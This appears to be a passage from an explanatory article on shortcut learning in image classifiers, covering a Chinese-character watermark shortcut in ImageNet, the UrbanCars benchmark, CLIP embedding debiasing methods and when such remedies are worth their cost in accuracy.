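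Methods that guess the groups have a similar problem. One such method, Just Train Twice, gives more weight to images that an early version of the model gets wrong. When the early model was trained for one pass through the data, it relied mostly on the background, and misleading objects reduced the final model's accuracy more than they did with ordinary training. When the early model was trained for two passes, misleading backgrounds caused the larger drop instead.

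Li and colleagues also found an unexpected shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points.

The watermark affected CLIP less. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell by 4.4 points overall but rose by 12 points on images of cartons. The average probability it gave to "carton" across all images rose by only 0.01 percentage points, so most of the overall drop must have another cause. For example, the watermark may have covered part of the object.

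Training on images with added watermarks reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy drop from 25.4 to 5.8 points in a later test, but hardly changed its drops on images with altered textures or backgrounds. Training on images with altered textures raised the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. This is weak evidence that a remedy for one shortcut strengthened another, because ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so a 6-point change is three images. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence of this.

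### Do later methods avoid this problem?

Li and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each known shortcut, using images in which that cue had been changed. Another classifier estimates which change a new image most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the drop in accuracy when both cues were misleading shrank from 69.2 to 5.9 points. The method doesn't need shortcut labels for each image, but someone must know every type of shortcut and be able to alter it.

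Projecting shortcuts out of a model's embeddings can lower worst-group accuracy, even when the shortcuts are correctly identified. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on frozen CLIP embeddings of UrbanCars. An ordinary classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 38.71%. A method that uses a language model to name the shortcuts and then projects them out reached 3.23%. When the researchers gave it the correct shortcuts, it reached 17.74%, less than half the ordinary classifier's accuracy.

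The two shortcuts appear to overlap in CLIP's embeddings. The cosine similarity between the background and object directions was 0.58, so removing one direction can leave part of the other behind and can also remove information about the car.

One method needs only class labels. It selects pairs of training images from different classes whose embeddings are unusually similar. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of the selected pairs shared a background type, an object type or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method then learns a linear transformation that pushes the embeddings of such pairs apart and pulls those of dissimilar images from the same class together.

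Mertia and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 81.18%, compared with 61.29% for the best competing method. This is the best evidence here that a method can reduce two shortcuts without either being identified in advance. However, the paper also gives 81.18% as the ordinary classifier's overall accuracy, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. The method could also do worse on classes that look alike. The most similar images of chimpanzees and siamangs may share an ape's body rather than a misleading background, and pushing them apart could distort useful features.

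### When is a remedy worth its cost?

Labels can be the largest cost. Sarridis and colleagues point out that each additional spurious attribute multiplies the number of groups. UrbanCars has 8 groups with two such attributes, and would have 64 with five. The rare groups also become much smaller. If three independent cues each match the class 95% of the time, all three mislead in only one training image in 8,000.

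It is hard to tell which remedy worked when there are so few images from the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods on small datasets with very strong correlations. Methods based on explanations of the model's answers generally did better than group DRO and DFR. The most consistent one added edited images to the training data to break the correlation. But the validation sets had too few images from the rare groups to choose the best settings reliably, and automatic group labelling also worked poorly.

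Whether a loss of average accuracy is acceptable depends on how often the correlation breaks in use. Suppose an ordinary classifier correctly classifies 98% of images that fit the correlation and 66% of those that break it, while a corrected one manages 95% and 87%. If all errors are equally bad, the corrected classifier is better only when more than one image in eight breaks the correlation. If missing a pedestrian in an unusual place is much worse than a false alarm, the corrected classifier may be worth using even when such images are rare. For the fixed harbour camera mentioned earlier, removing the context could cause more errors than it prevents.
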